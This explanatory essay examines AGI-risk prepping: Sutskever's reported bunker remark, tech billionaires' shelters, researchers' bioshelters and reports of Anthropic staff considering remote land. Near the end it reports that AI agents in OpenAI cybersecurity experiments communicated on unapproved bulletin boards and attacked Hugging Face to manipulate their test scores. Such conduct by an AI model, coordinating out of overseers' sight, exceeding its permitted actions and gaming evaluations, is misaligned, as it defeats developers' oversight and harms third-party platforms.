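# Bunkers and personal prepping as responses to AGI risk

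## What Sutskever said about a bunker, and what he meant

Prepping means storing supplies, securing a refuge or changing one's plans to get through a future disaster. People have long prepped for nuclear war and pandemics. In recent years some have also begun to prep for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. They include wealthy founders of technology companies, AI researchers, and people outside the field who worry about where the research leads. Probably the best-known remark on the subject came from inside OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT and is trying to build AGI.

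In the summer of 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, laid out a plan to a group of new researchers. "Once we all get into the bunker," he began, and a researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever replied. He added that it was "going to be optional whether you want to get into the bunker". The journalist Karen Hao (2025) made the exchange public almost two years later in *'We're Definitely Going to Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI'*.

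Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI. Before that, he had studied under Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, and worked with him on AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that many experts treat as the start of modern AI. By mid-2023 he was giving half of his time to safety, after years of working mostly on making models more capable. That July he and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, announced a new team to deal with the dangers of superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that they thought it could arrive by the end of the decade. Such teams worried most about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend.

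He also held what people in the field call short timelines, the belief that AGI will arrive within a few years, at most about a decade. Hinton and another person who knew his thinking told Hao that he considered AGI imminent. In public he was more guarded. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him for a date early in 2023, he declined to give a number and said that optimists who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. In the same interview he called AGI "an ambiguous term" and suggested that an average college undergraduate would count as one. A machine at that level would be no reason to build a bunker, so his remark to the new researchers presumably concerned something much stronger. This fits Hao's account of him that summer as preoccupied with an AGI that would surpass humanity and transform civilization.

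### Who heard it

The Atlantic published Hao's article, an adaptation from the then-forthcoming book *Empire of AI*, on 15 May 2025. The book draws on interviews with about 90 current and former OpenAI employees. The bunker story comes from three people, who confirm different parts of it.

The first source, the researcher who interrupted, provided all of the quoted dialogue, so the exact wording depends on one person's memory. Hao does not name this researcher. The other two sources confirmed that Sutskever "commonly mentioned" such a bunker, according to the long extract in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. Hao does not place either of them at the meeting. Their confirmation is in one way stronger evidence than the scene itself, because a remark Sutskever made often is unlikely to be a misheard phrase or a single odd moment. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had a plan. Hao's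 scene includes no site, budget or date, and no sign that anyone besides Sutskever had agreed to the idea.

The evidence for why Sutskever wanted a bunker is weaker than the evidence that he made the remark. Hao gives the reason in two sentences without quotation marks, between the two quoted replies: governments around the world would intensely desire such a powerful technology, and the core scientists working on it would need protection. The position and grammar of these sentences ("would surely become", "would need to be") suggest that Hao is relaying Sutskever's argument as the researcher remembered it. But because they are a paraphrase, a reader cannot tell how much of the phrasing, or of the emphasis on governments, was Sutskever's.

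The article's framing also affected how people received the anecdote. The article is mainly about the struggle over who would run OpenAI, and it circulated under a second headline, The Atlantic's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman*. The first headline presents the bunker as the news, but under the second it is an opening scene that introduces one of the main characters.

### What the bunker was for

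Many readers thought the bunker was a shelter from the AI itself, and Sutskever's worries in 2023 lend this some support. According to a profile in Fortune (2023), he had told a magazine that his new focus was how to stop an artificial superintelligence from going rogue. He told Patel that he would not underestimate the difficulty of aligning models smarter than people, which might be "capable of misrepresenting their intentions".

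The order of events in the remark fits this reading poorly. The bunker was to come before OpenAI *released* AGI, and a company chooses whether to release something. When Patel asked how sure a developer should be before releasing a model, Sutskever answered that the more capable the model, the more confident the developer must be. By that standard, OpenAI would release AGI only once it had very good grounds to think the system safe. A chief scientist who expected it to turn against people would have a reason to keep it switched off rather than release it and rely on a bunker. A bunker would also be a poor defence against a hostile machine that could outthink everyone inside, and someone who spent half his working week on the problem is unlikely to have missed that. He may still have wanted some insurance against a mistake, but the quoted words neither suggest this nor rule it out.

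The two paraphrased sentences point to a different threat, from other people and above all states, in the unsettled period around AGI's arrival. Sutskever had at least considered this threat a few months before the meeting, when Patel raised it in an interview. Patel asked whether he worried about foreign governments sending spies or attacking OpenAI to get its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever copies them to run it. "You absolutely can't discount that," Sutskever said, and he predicted that it would be a problem for everyone building such systems. He praised the company's security staff and said he was not worried about a leak. Still, he regarded state interest in OpenAI's work as a real possibility, and a concern for guarding the weights could easily extend to guarding the people who know how to make them.

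A bunker does not fit this purpose perfectly either. It might protect scientists from a missile, a kidnapping or a riot, but it would do little against the United States government, which could send officials with a court order. A guarded site where the work could go on seems to fit the reasoning better, and Sutskever may have used "bunker" loosely to mean one. This is a guess, since Hao's sources do not describe what he had in mind.

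Sutskever may not have meant the bunker as a plan at all. His offer to make entry optional sounds deadpan, and a running joke would also explain why two other people had often heard him mention a bunker. But the one witness who described the scene, a researcher, took him to be in earnest. The researcher told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group of people "who believe that building AGI will bring about a rapture", and added, "Literally, a rapture." In some Christian teaching, the rapture is when believers rise to meet God and leave everyone else behind. On this account, Sutskever talked about a bunker because he was convinced that an enormous change was coming and that the people in the room were at the centre of it.

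The rapture comment deserves some caution because it is one colleague's description of what other people believe, and Sutskever's quoted words contain nothing religious. It also suits a theme of the book. In an interview with the news programme Democracy Now!, which The Singju Post transcribed, Hao said that *Empire of AI* opens with a line Altman quoted on his blog in 2013, ending "The most successful people build religions." Hao therefore had good reason to keep the rapture quotation, though that does not make it inaccurate. People around Sutskever did describe him to Hao as more excited and more afraid than ever before.

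Of the three readings, protection from governments and turmoil has the best support, because it is the only one the account backs with a reason that appears to be Sutskever's own. This reading is compatible with the colleague's view, since a person can believe that AGI will remake the world and also draw the practical conclusion that armies will want it.

### How the reason dropped out

Most people encountered the remark in shorter retellings, which tended to leave out the role of governments. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025), published in Fortune on 20 May, explains that Sutskever thought his colleagues would need protection because states would covet the technology. But its headline suggests a refuge for "the day when machines become smarter than man". The article also attributes the remark about optional entry to "people present at the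 time", whereas Hao attributed it to one such person.

Other writers left out the reason. In *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*, a piece for the technology site Futurism, Noor Al-Sibai joined Sutskever's two replies into one quotation and omitted the sentences about governments that had separated them. Al-Sibai also wrote that two other people present at the exchange had confirmed it, whereas Hao had cited two people as witnesses to Sutskever's habit of talking about a bunker, not to this exchange.

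NDTV's *OpenAI Co-Founder's Doomsday Bunker Plan for AGI Apocalypse Revealed* (2025) opens with a bunker to protect researchers in an end-of-the-world "rapture" that the release of AGI would set off. Sutskever spoke of a bunker, but the word "rapture" came from the researcher who described to Hao what Sutskever and others believed. The article also turns an idea about salvation into one about destruction. VICE said the word was not a metaphor, compared the bunker to the fallout vaults of a video game, and ended by saying, as though the bunker existed, that Sutskever would always have it.

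In October 2025, the BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* included the remark among reports of Mark Zuckerberg's underground space in Hawaii and Reid Hoffman's talk of "apocalypse insurance". The article notes that it is unclear whom Sutskever meant by "we". But it presents him as one of many people in the industry who seem afraid of what they are building, and it leaves out the reason for the bunker in Hao's account, that governments would covet AGI. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, summarizing the BBC, also grouped him with Zuckerberg and Hoffman.

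It is misleading for these articles to group Sutskever with founders who prepare privately. A founder who buys a retreat, or who keeps a private stockpile as Altman has done, pays for it personally and decides whom to let in, usually family and friends. Sutskever was talking to employees about a bunker that OpenAI would build. In Hao's paraphrase, it was for the core scientists, because of their work on the technology. Its purpose was closer to that of the security a government gives its weapons designers than to that of a personal shelter. Private shelters might have saved the same lives in a crisis, but they would not have kept the project's staff together and available to OpenAI. The bunker would also have excluded nearly everyone else affected by the release of AGI, and Hao's account does not record anyone at the meeting raising this.

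### What came of it

The bunker idea presupposed that OpenAI would be the right custodian of AGI, and Sutskever was losing confidence in that at the time. Hao writes that Sutskever began talking about a bunker more regularly around the middle of 2023, when he also came to doubt that the company could reach AGI or bear the responsibility with Altman as its leader. He told three board members that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI".

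In November 2023 Sutskever and the rest of the board majority removed Altman. Within days Sutskever said that he "deeply regrets" his part and threatened to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, Fortune). Altman returned. Sutskever left in May 2024, at the same time as Leike, according to Fortune (2024). By June he was starting a company, Safe Superintelligence, to build safe superintelligence (Hetzner 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*). It had reached a valuation of $32 billion by October 2025, when he gave a deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he had left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, CTech reported.

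He also testified about his later break with Altman at the trial in May 2026. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that, in his view, the way Altman behaved was "not conducive" to achieving anything ambitious, such as building AGI safely. Neither he nor OpenAI answered when Hetzner and Ivanova asked for comment about the bunker in May 2025, though the request was sent outside office hours. Neither is known to have commented publicly on it since, and there is no known report that OpenAI chose a site, hired a builder or dug anything.

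## What technology billionaires have built and bought

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was storing supplies for a disaster years before Sutskever talked about a bunker. The New Yorker profiled Altman in October 2016, when he ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator and led OpenAI with Elon Musk. SFist (2016) quoted a passage in which he told people from a start-up that his hobbies were racing cars, flying rented planes and, as "one odd one", prepping for survival. He said he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks from the Israeli military and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. He also had land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to.

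The first threat Sam Altman named was a synthetic virus, which worried him because a Dutch laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu much more contagious. He then named AI "that attacks us" and nuclear war over scarce resources. If a pandemic came, his backup plan was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand. His supplies would be far more useful in a pandemic or a nuclear war than against a hostile AI, unless the AI caused one of those.

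Altman later said that such preparations would be useless against AGI. In October 2023, a few months after Sutskever's remark, Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal asked him on stage whether AI worried him enough to have a bunker. According to Business Insider, he said no, then said he had "structures", which he did not describe. "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong," he added, and he called the question ridiculous. He had endorsed a statement that year ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so he was not dismissing the danger. His answer was offhand, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that he keeps his supplies as insurance against AGI.

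Altman gave a little more detail on Theo Von's podcast, in an episode that Metacast's *#599* (2025) dates to 23 July 2025. He said he had underground basements with heavy concrete reinforcement but nothing he would call a bunker, to which Von replied, "That's a bunker, dude." Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid 'people dropping bombs again'* connects the basements to war rather than AI. Reinforced rooms are also useful against intruders, a risk that well-known executives have long had to consider. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* describes his public response to a firebombing in 2026, and a shooting near his property soon afterwards that the company said was unrelated. Those attacks came too late to explain the basements.

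### Zuckerberg's shelter and Thiel's land

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has built on a much larger scale. His compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai included an underground space of roughly 5,000 square feet, according to a 2023 Wired report cited in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025). *THE BUNKER CLASS* (Stacy, 2026), a post on a personal newsletter, gives more details from the planning documents that Wired obtained. The shelter has its own energy and food supplies, and its door is made of metal filled with concrete. The projected cost of more than $270 million is for the whole 1,400-acre estate, including more than a dozen buildings. Two of these are mansions with a combined 57,000 square feet, more than ten times the size of the shelter.

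Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that his underground space was just a "little shelter" and not a doomsday bunker. This is hard to accept completely, because an ordinary basement doesn't have that kind of door or independent supplies. These features suggest that he wants to be able to stay underground for a while, but they don't show what he expects to be hiding from. Neither account quotes him giving AI as a reason. An article in The Conversation offers another explanation for such land purchases, that billionaires like Zuckerberg are trying to establish "medieval-style fiefdoms" and only look as though they are prepping.

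The press reported in 2017 that Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, had obtained a New Zealand passport. He also owns a large property in the country. Harrison Dupré writes that Thiel intends to flee there if society collapses. The most specific evidence for this is the backup plan that Altman, not Thiel, described in the 2016 profile, and that plan was for a pandemic. Thiel may well regard New Zealand as a refuge, but he had the passport years before the present race to build AGI, so that race cannot have been his original reason.

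### Hoffman's estimate

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman told The New Yorker's Evan Osnos in January 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some level of "apocalypse insurance", such as an underground bunker, according to domain-b's *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* (2017). Reports on the subject often repeat this figure.

Hoffman's figure was a guess about people he knew. In the wording that Stacy quotes, he said "fifty-plus percent" and likened the purchase to buying a holiday home that doubles as a safety blanket. NZEDGE's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan* repeats his remark that "buying a house in New Zealand" was "kind of a wink, wink, say no more". This definition is so loose that a billionaire with a house abroad could count as insured whatever the reason for buying it. The same article quotes a luxury estate agent who told CNN that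 none of his clients say they are preparing for the end of the world. Buyers may be hiding their motives from the agent, or Hoffman may have assumed a motive that many of them didn't have.

The preppers Osnos interviewed worried about pandemics, an earthquake in San Francisco, attacks on the electricity grid, and political breakdown, though they thought less about what would start a crisis than about the disorder afterwards. He described them in early 2017 on Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*. Steve Huffman, the head of Reddit, had eye surgery so that he would not depend on glasses or contact lenses if supplies stopped. He also kept food, guns and ammunition, as well as motorcycles for leaving town quickly. Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook employee, bought five acres on an island in the Pacific Northwest during the 2016 presidential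 campaign and equipped them with generators, solar panels and thousands of rounds of ammunition.

AI came up in those conversations mainly as a cause of unemployment. Osnos's sources thought that driverless vehicles and other automation could turn people who lost their jobs against the people who made the technology. Max Levchin, another co-founder of PayPal, called this fear "the pitchforks". Hoffman also spoke of a backlash against Silicon Valley. According to a review in The Conversation, he and the investor Mark Cuban worried that unemployed people might form vengeful mobs. A founder could have this fear without believing in AGI, since software that can drive a truck would be enough to put people out of work.

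The timing of sales also suggests that AGI was not the main reason. The bunker company Rising S told Business Insider in 2021 that it had sold 232 high-end bunkers in a decade, 200 of them in the previous five years. Those orders came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the present race to build AGI. This is one seller's count, and it covers rich customers of every kind. Zuckerberg's shelter became public only in 2023, so its timing is less informative. These purchases are weak evidence of what industry insiders think about AGI. Fear of disease, war or unrest, or a wish for privacy, can explain most of them, and people who buy nothing of the kind rarely make the news.

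### How AI became the motive

Later reports give AI much more weight. Harrison Dupré, following the BBC's October 2025 article, writes that Altman has guns, gold and property to turn to "in the event of AI-inflicted armageddon". The evidence is the 2016 inventory, which Altman had introduced with a story about bird flu. The article's other examples were also already public: Thiel's passport, Zuckerberg's shelter and the bunker Sutskever talked about.

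Der Spiegel published a story on the subject on 27 November 2026, which the Russian business outlet RBC (2026) summarized under a headline about "AI princes" getting ready for the end of the world. According to a longer summary by the Russian site Life.ru (2026), the story covers Zuckerberg's ranch, Altman's supplies from the 2016 interview, Thiel's property abroad, and Musk's company town in Texas and plans for Mars. It adds that AI companies are reportedly modelling a cyberattack that would disable the financial system, the internet, power stations and water supplies at the same time. This is more relevant than further details about Zuckerberg's ranch because it concerns a danger the companies associate with their own technology. But a company can model a cyberattack in order to prevent one, so the exercise is not evidence that its executives plan to flee.

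In December the German newspaper Bild reported growing demand for shelters and said that half of Silicon Valley billionaires have apocalypse insurance, according to the Russian news site Vesti. The radio station Govorit Moskva's summary of the story credits the estimate to Hoffman without mentioning that it is almost ten years old. Vesti's version values Zuckerberg's estate at about $300 million and repeats the list of Altman's gold, gas masks and antibiotics. It links these preparations to AI by citing Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, who thinks that AI could make chemical, biological and autonomous weapons easier to obtain. Metreweli is not one of the shelter buyers, though her warning is a reason to take the danger seriously.

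The journalist Daniel Schurter writes on the Swiss site watson that Thiel has left for Argentina. The headline, *Techmilliardär Peter Thiel flüchtet vor dem Weltuntergang?*, translates as "Tech billionaire Peter Thiel is fleeing the end of the world?", but he may have moved for other reasons, such as tax, politics or family.

The recent coverage doesn't establish that AI has become a bigger worry for these founders since 2016, or that some now value their retreats more because of it, though both are quite possible. Neither Life.ru's summary nor Vesti's quotes a founder who bought or built anything because of AGI.

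### Guards and neighbours

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff doubts that such preparations would work even in the disasters they are meant for. *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (Rushkoff, 2022) describes a paid trip to the desert, where he expected to give a speech about the future of technology. His audience was five men from technology investing and hedge funds, at least two of them billionaires, who wanted to ask about shelters. He does not name them, so the story depends on his word.

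The men asked whether Alaska or New Zealand would suffer less from climate change, and whether a shelter needed its own air supply. Then the head of a brokerage, who had almost finished an underground bunker system, asked how he could keep authority over his guards after "the event". By this they meant environmental collapse, unrest, a nuclear explosion, a solar storm, a virus or a computer attack. They did not mention an AI acting on its own. The closest they came was suggesting that robots might replace the guards, if someone could develop them in time.

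The group spent the rest of the hour discussing how to control their guards. One man had arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound on a signal, but he couldn't pay them once money was worthless, and armed men could choose their own leader. The group considered food stores with combination locks that only the owner could open, and disciplinary collars for the guards. Rushkoff told them to treat their guards as friends now, which the group found naive. He had identified a real weakness in the plan, because a billionaire's power over other people depends largely on money and courts, and the plan assumes that both have stopped working.

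Rushkoff also thinks the buildings are fragile. Contaminated soil in a sealed underground garden cannot be replaced, and a private island needs deliveries of food and spare parts, which makes its owner more dependent on supply chains than someone in a city. These objections matter much less for a few weeks in a basement than for a refuge that must last for years, and he concedes that an island might be a good place to wait out a temporary plague.

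Neighbours are the other difficulty. Rushkoff told The Independent that "successful prepping is a team sport". JC Cole, a former head of the American chamber of commerce in Latvia, wrote to Rushkoff after he first published the story. Cole was setting up farms near New York where investors could shelter, wanted a doctor and a dentist at each one, and made the same point: "The only way to protect your family is with a group." He worried less about gangs than about a woman at the end of the driveway, holding a baby and asking for food. His solution was to help local farms feed the region, so that fewer hungry people would come to the gate.

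### Whether an escape plan weakens prevention

Rushkoff objects on moral grounds that people who expect to escape a disaster have less reason to stop it. Economists would call this moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. He thinks the men in the desert were working out whether they could earn enough to protect themselves from damage their own businesses were causing.

When acquaintances told Levchin their plans for the apocalypse, he asked how much they had given to their local homeless shelter. Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* and tried survivalism himself in the 1970s, told Osnos that he had become more impressed by society's resilience than by its frailty. He thought the harder and more likely problem was how to look after people in need while life went on. Critics similarly argue that nuclear bunkers make nuclear war seem survivable and distract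 people from preventing it (Fortune, 2024).

A retreat costs a billionaire a small fraction of their wealth. An apartment in a converted missile silo in Kansas sold for about $3 million, which is 0.3 percent of a $1 billion fortune. A founder can pay that and still fund safety research or lobby for regulation. Many of the people Osnos interviewed called what they were doing hedging, and one chief executive told him he was not predicting the end of the world.

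The evidence on either side is anecdotal. Levchin asked his question as a challenge and did not report what his acquaintances had given. Cole had found no investors when Rushkoff wrote about him, while companies selling private luxury shelters attracted plenty of interest. That fits Rushkoff's view that rich preppers want to escape alone, but investors may have doubted that the farms would make money. Altman's conduct fits both sides. He had supplies for years and still warned publicly about extinction, but he also kept building the technology he was warning about. Neither Rushkoff nor Osnos's interviewees compared founders who own a retreat with similar founders who don't, which would be necessary to find out whether owning one changes behaviour.

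The objection that a retreat makes its owner careless about AGI risk depends on whether the owner thinks the retreat would work. Altman said that his would not help if AGI went wrong, and a founder who agrees with him has as much reason as anyone to prevent that outcome. The objection is stronger for the harms that Osnos's sources feared in 2017, mass unemployment and the anger that might follow. A rich person could escape those on an island, and so might do less to prevent them.

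## How AI researchers and people worried about AI risk prepare

Some AI researchers say they are preparing for a disaster caused by AI. In August 2025 the journalist Rob Price described several of them, along with other people who share their worry, in Business Insider. One is "Henry", an AI researcher who asked for a pseudonym. According to a summary, Briefly's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*, Henry thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that AI will threaten all human life in the next few years. He gives a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits and has sworn off romantic relationships as part of the same mission. In case it fails, he is preparing a bioshelter, a sealed room or tent supplied with filtered air. He expects the home-built version to cost less than $10,000.

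Henry's estimate is high, though other people in the field have given similar ones. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent and "sometimes far higher". Henry's 50 percent is a poor guide to the value of his shelter, because it refers to a threat to everyone, and a tent is useful only in a catastrophe that some people survive. He may think such a catastrophe is much more or much less likely than extinction.

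His spending is also relevant to Rushkoff's worry that people with an escape plan stop trying to prevent the disaster. If Henry earned $150,000 a year, he would donate $50,000 of it, at least five times the one-off cost of the shelter. He is only one case, but he has clearly committed more to his donations than to the shelter.

Among Price's other subjects, James Norris set up a refuge in Southeast Asia. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said he had stopped saving for retirement. That decision is harder to interpret than a shelter, because it would make equal sense for someone who expected to die before retirement age or someone who expected AI to make everyone rich.

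Ulrik Horn recommends bioshelters, and his company, Fønix, sells them for $39,000, roughly four times Henry's budget. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* asks what to make of an AI expert who predicts the apocalypse and then offers to sell you a bunker. The question conflates two people, since Henry makes the prediction and Horn sells the shelters. Horn has a financial interest in other people's fear, but someone who sincerely feared engineered diseases might well start the same company. Buyers have more reason to discount his view of how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can check, than his claims about the shelter, which anyone can test with a particle counter and a pressure gauge. It is unclear whether Fønix had delivered any shelters by late 2026.

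### How a bioshelter works

A fan pushes outside air through a HEPA filter, a dense mat of fibres that catches at least 99.97 percent of particles 0.3 micrometres across, roughly the size that slips through most easily. Most bacteria are larger and so are easier to catch. Viruses are smaller, but they usually travel in droplets or move so erratically that they hit a fibre. If all the air came in through the filter, the air inside would hold about one germ for every 3,300 in the same volume outside.

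The fan also solves the problem of leaks through the tent's seams and zip, which nobody can make perfectly tight at home. It raises the pressure inside a little, until air leaves through the gaps as fast as it comes in. Because air flows outward at every gap, germs cannot easily drift in. Hospitals protect patients with very weak immune systems in the same way. The pressure difference can be just a few pascals, compared with atmospheric pressure of about 100,000. Outdoors, it must exceed the pressure of the wind, which is around 15 pascals at five metres per second, so there is good reason to put the tent inside a house.

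The same airflow keeps the occupants from suffocating. A person sitting still breathes out about 18 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. With 20 cubic metres of fresh air an hour for each person, carbon dioxide settles at 0.09 percentage points above the outdoor level, which is stuffy but harmless. A small fan can supply that much air. If the fan stops, the pressure disappears almost at once and carbon dioxide starts to build up, so the shelter needs a battery or another off-grid power source.

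How long people can stay inside depends on their food and water. An adult who eats 2,200 kilocalories a day needs roughly 550 grams of dry food a day, or 200 kilograms a year. Three litres of drinking water a day comes to more than a tonne a year, so a long stay in a tent requires a working tap or a way to purify outside water. People also have to dispose of their waste, and they risk letting germs in every time they go through the door.

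The occupants must also get in before they are infected, because a filter can't remove a virus they already carry in their lungs. A disease that spreads for two weeks before anyone has symptoms could infect the owner before they hear about it. Henry's shelter therefore depends on an early warning, or on his willingness to move into a tent over what may be a false alarm.

### What a bioshelter protects against

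Bioshelters are meant to protect people from engineered pandemics, diseases that someone has designed to spread more easily or kill more people than natural ones. AI could help more people design them. Bill Gates told NBC in September 2026 that AI was "powerful enough to cause a billion deaths" and that malicious people with the latest AI tools were an unprecedented weapon, according to The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026). A billion people is about an eighth of the world's population, so most people would survive such a disaster. Someone who could avoid breathing other people's air for a few months, until a vaccine arrived or the wave passed, would have a better chance than most.

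Mirror bacteria would be harder to prepare for. These are hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Kate Adamala and other scientists warned in Science in December 2024 that immune systems might fail to recognise them, and that they could infect plants and animals as well as people. A HEPA filter would stop them as well as ordinary bacteria. But they could persist in soil and water indefinitely, so someone who left the tent after a year, when the food ran out, might face the same danger as before, and failing crops as well. The tent would therefore help mainly if other people found a defence while its owner was inside.

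A bioshelter does little against most of the other disasters that people associate with AI. Its walls won't stop a blast or an intruder, and its HEPA filter won't remove poisonous gases unless the builder adds a layer of activated carbon. Huxiu's *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, worries most that a sufficiently powerful AI could do physical damage through computer networks, even without a body. Such an attack could cut off the electricity and water that a shelter needs. Against a misaligned AI that set out to kill everyone, a bioshelter would offer even less protection than a bunker, and would help only if the AI used a germ and then never checked for survivors.

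### The Anthropic land report

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that people at Anthropic had considered remote land in the United States as a refuge from an AI disaster. Retellings of the report differ on whether this is a current plan.

The Korea Daily's article of 27 September describes some employees as "scouting remote properties to establish private refuges". Its headline says tech workers are buying bunkers, but the text doesn't mention a purchase. Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, cites the Journal and other media for the weaker claim that some early employees are considering land so they can leave quickly if AI goes wrong. The Huxiu article later describes the people building AI as secretly pouring concrete for underground fortresses, which goes far beyond its reporting on Anthropic.

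*В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, also cites the Journal. It reports that in the company's early days, people at Anthropic seriously discussed buying land, but that no purchase had taken place.

The most likely explanation is a translation error. Huxiu applies the word "early" to the employees and Vesti.az applies it to the period, and a translator could easily confuse the two. Huxiu's reading has more support, since The Korea Daily also describes the search as current. But these outlets all depend on the Journal, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than two independent reports would be. The safest conclusion is that some early employees have talked seriously about buying land, perhaps recently, and that there is no evidence that anyone bought any.

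How much an outsider can learn from the story depends on the date. Anthropic's founders started the company in 2021 because they thought advanced AI could be dangerous, so it would hardly be surprising if some of the first employees had talked about refuges then. If people who work with the company's newest models began looking for land in 2026, an outsider could infer more about how they think the work is going.

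DoNews' *Anthropic员工秘密筹划AI失控避难预案* (2026), a short Chinese news item, reports that Anthropic employees are planning hidden shelters in a private Slack channel and treat a phrase about nothing ever being calm again as their creed. It also reports Anthropic's reply that its more than 3,500 employees hold varied views and that such discussions are a normal part of thinking about the ethics of technology. This is weak evidence of what Anthropic said because, according to a notice under the item, an AI model generated the text. The Korea Daily reports that some employees have laptop stickers with a similar phrase, "There is no going back to normal". The stickers may be a joke, and the AI model that wrote the DoNews item may have made the phrase sound more solemn.

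If the reply is accurate, it is reasonable, but it neither confirms nor denies that employees were looking for land. Given the number of staff, though, even 20 people with such a plan would be fewer than 1 percent of them.

There is much better evidence for the fear behind the report than for the land. Early in September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees publicly confirmed parts of this. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could be that deadly. The Korea Daily reported that Coxon had considered moving into safety research before deciding to leave. Neither the resignation nor Hubinger's statement is evidence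 that either of them has a shelter.

### How common this is

People outside the companies have also described their preparations, mostly on forums about AI risk. One person bought land in order to be self-sufficient, another mentioned family houses in a Swedish forest, and others wrote that they had changed nothing. These reports don't always describe something a person did because of AI, since a family may have enjoyed a forest house for decades before anyone thought of it as a refuge from AI.

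No known survey shows what share of AI researchers, or of people worried about AI, have prepared in any of these ways. The forum threads can't be used to estimate it, since someone who has bought a farm has more to write about than someone who hasn't. Press reports have the same bias here as they do with billionaires' retreats, so both sources probably make preparation look more common than it is. But some people keep quiet about their supplies so that neighbours won't ask for them, and Henry agreed to talk only under another name.

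### Whether the community exaggerates the danger

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that close-knit communities reinforce extreme views. Many of the people who worry most about AI belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, or to the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about uncontrollable AI since the 2000s. The Korea Daily, drawing on the Journal, writes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, already agreed with Yudkowsky as a doctoral student in physics. In a group like this, someone who hears ten friends put the risk at 50 percent may count ten independent opinions, even though all ten have read the same few essays. People who find the number absurd tend to leave, which raises the group's average estimate without any new evidence.

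At least one plan from the community seems to support Thorstad's view. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, shared the community's outlook and invested $500 million in Anthropic. Court filings from FTX's bankruptcy revealed in 2023 that people at its charitable foundation had discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru. They wanted to build a shelter there so that most effective altruists would survive a disaster that killed between 50 and 99.99 percent of humanity. The plan was never carried out. Nauru already has more than 10,000 inhabitants, and a group with more outsiders would probably have dropped the idea sooner for that reason alone.

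Defenders of the community can reply that the reasons for concern must be judged on their merits, wherever they came from. Some of those reasons don't depend on the community. The research group METR found that about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity experiments had exchanged information on unapproved bulletin boards, The Korea Daily reports. About 700 of them took part in attacks on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to manipulate their test scores. Coxon told the Journal that the findings had deeply shocked him and his colleagues. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can get around the limits their developers set, but much weaker evidence that they could cause human extinction. Huxiu's article, despite its alarmed tone, also says there is a large gap between the two.

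In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad also doubts that AI systems could improve themselves explosively, partly because good research ideas get harder to find as a field advances. AI companies are in effect testing this argument by giving more of their research to their own models. Huxiu reports that Claude already takes part in 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development.

Some aides to President Trump have made a cruder version of the sociological objection. According to The Korea Daily, they see Coxon's resignation as a manoeuvre by effective altruists to get strict regulation. Even if they were right about the motive, the incident at OpenAI would still have happened.

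Thorstad's point is strongest for people who can't assess the technical arguments and must rely on insiders' beliefs. They should treat Henry's 50 percent and his friends' similar figures as closer to one opinion than to many. They should treat shelters the same way, since people copy their friends' precautions as well as their estimates. But social pressure at an AI company also pushes estimates of risk down. Anthropic is reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion, which gives employees who own shares a strong financial reason to believe the work is safe. Hubinger nonetheless endorsed Coxon's warning while still working there.

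## Whether personal preparation makes sense under short timelines

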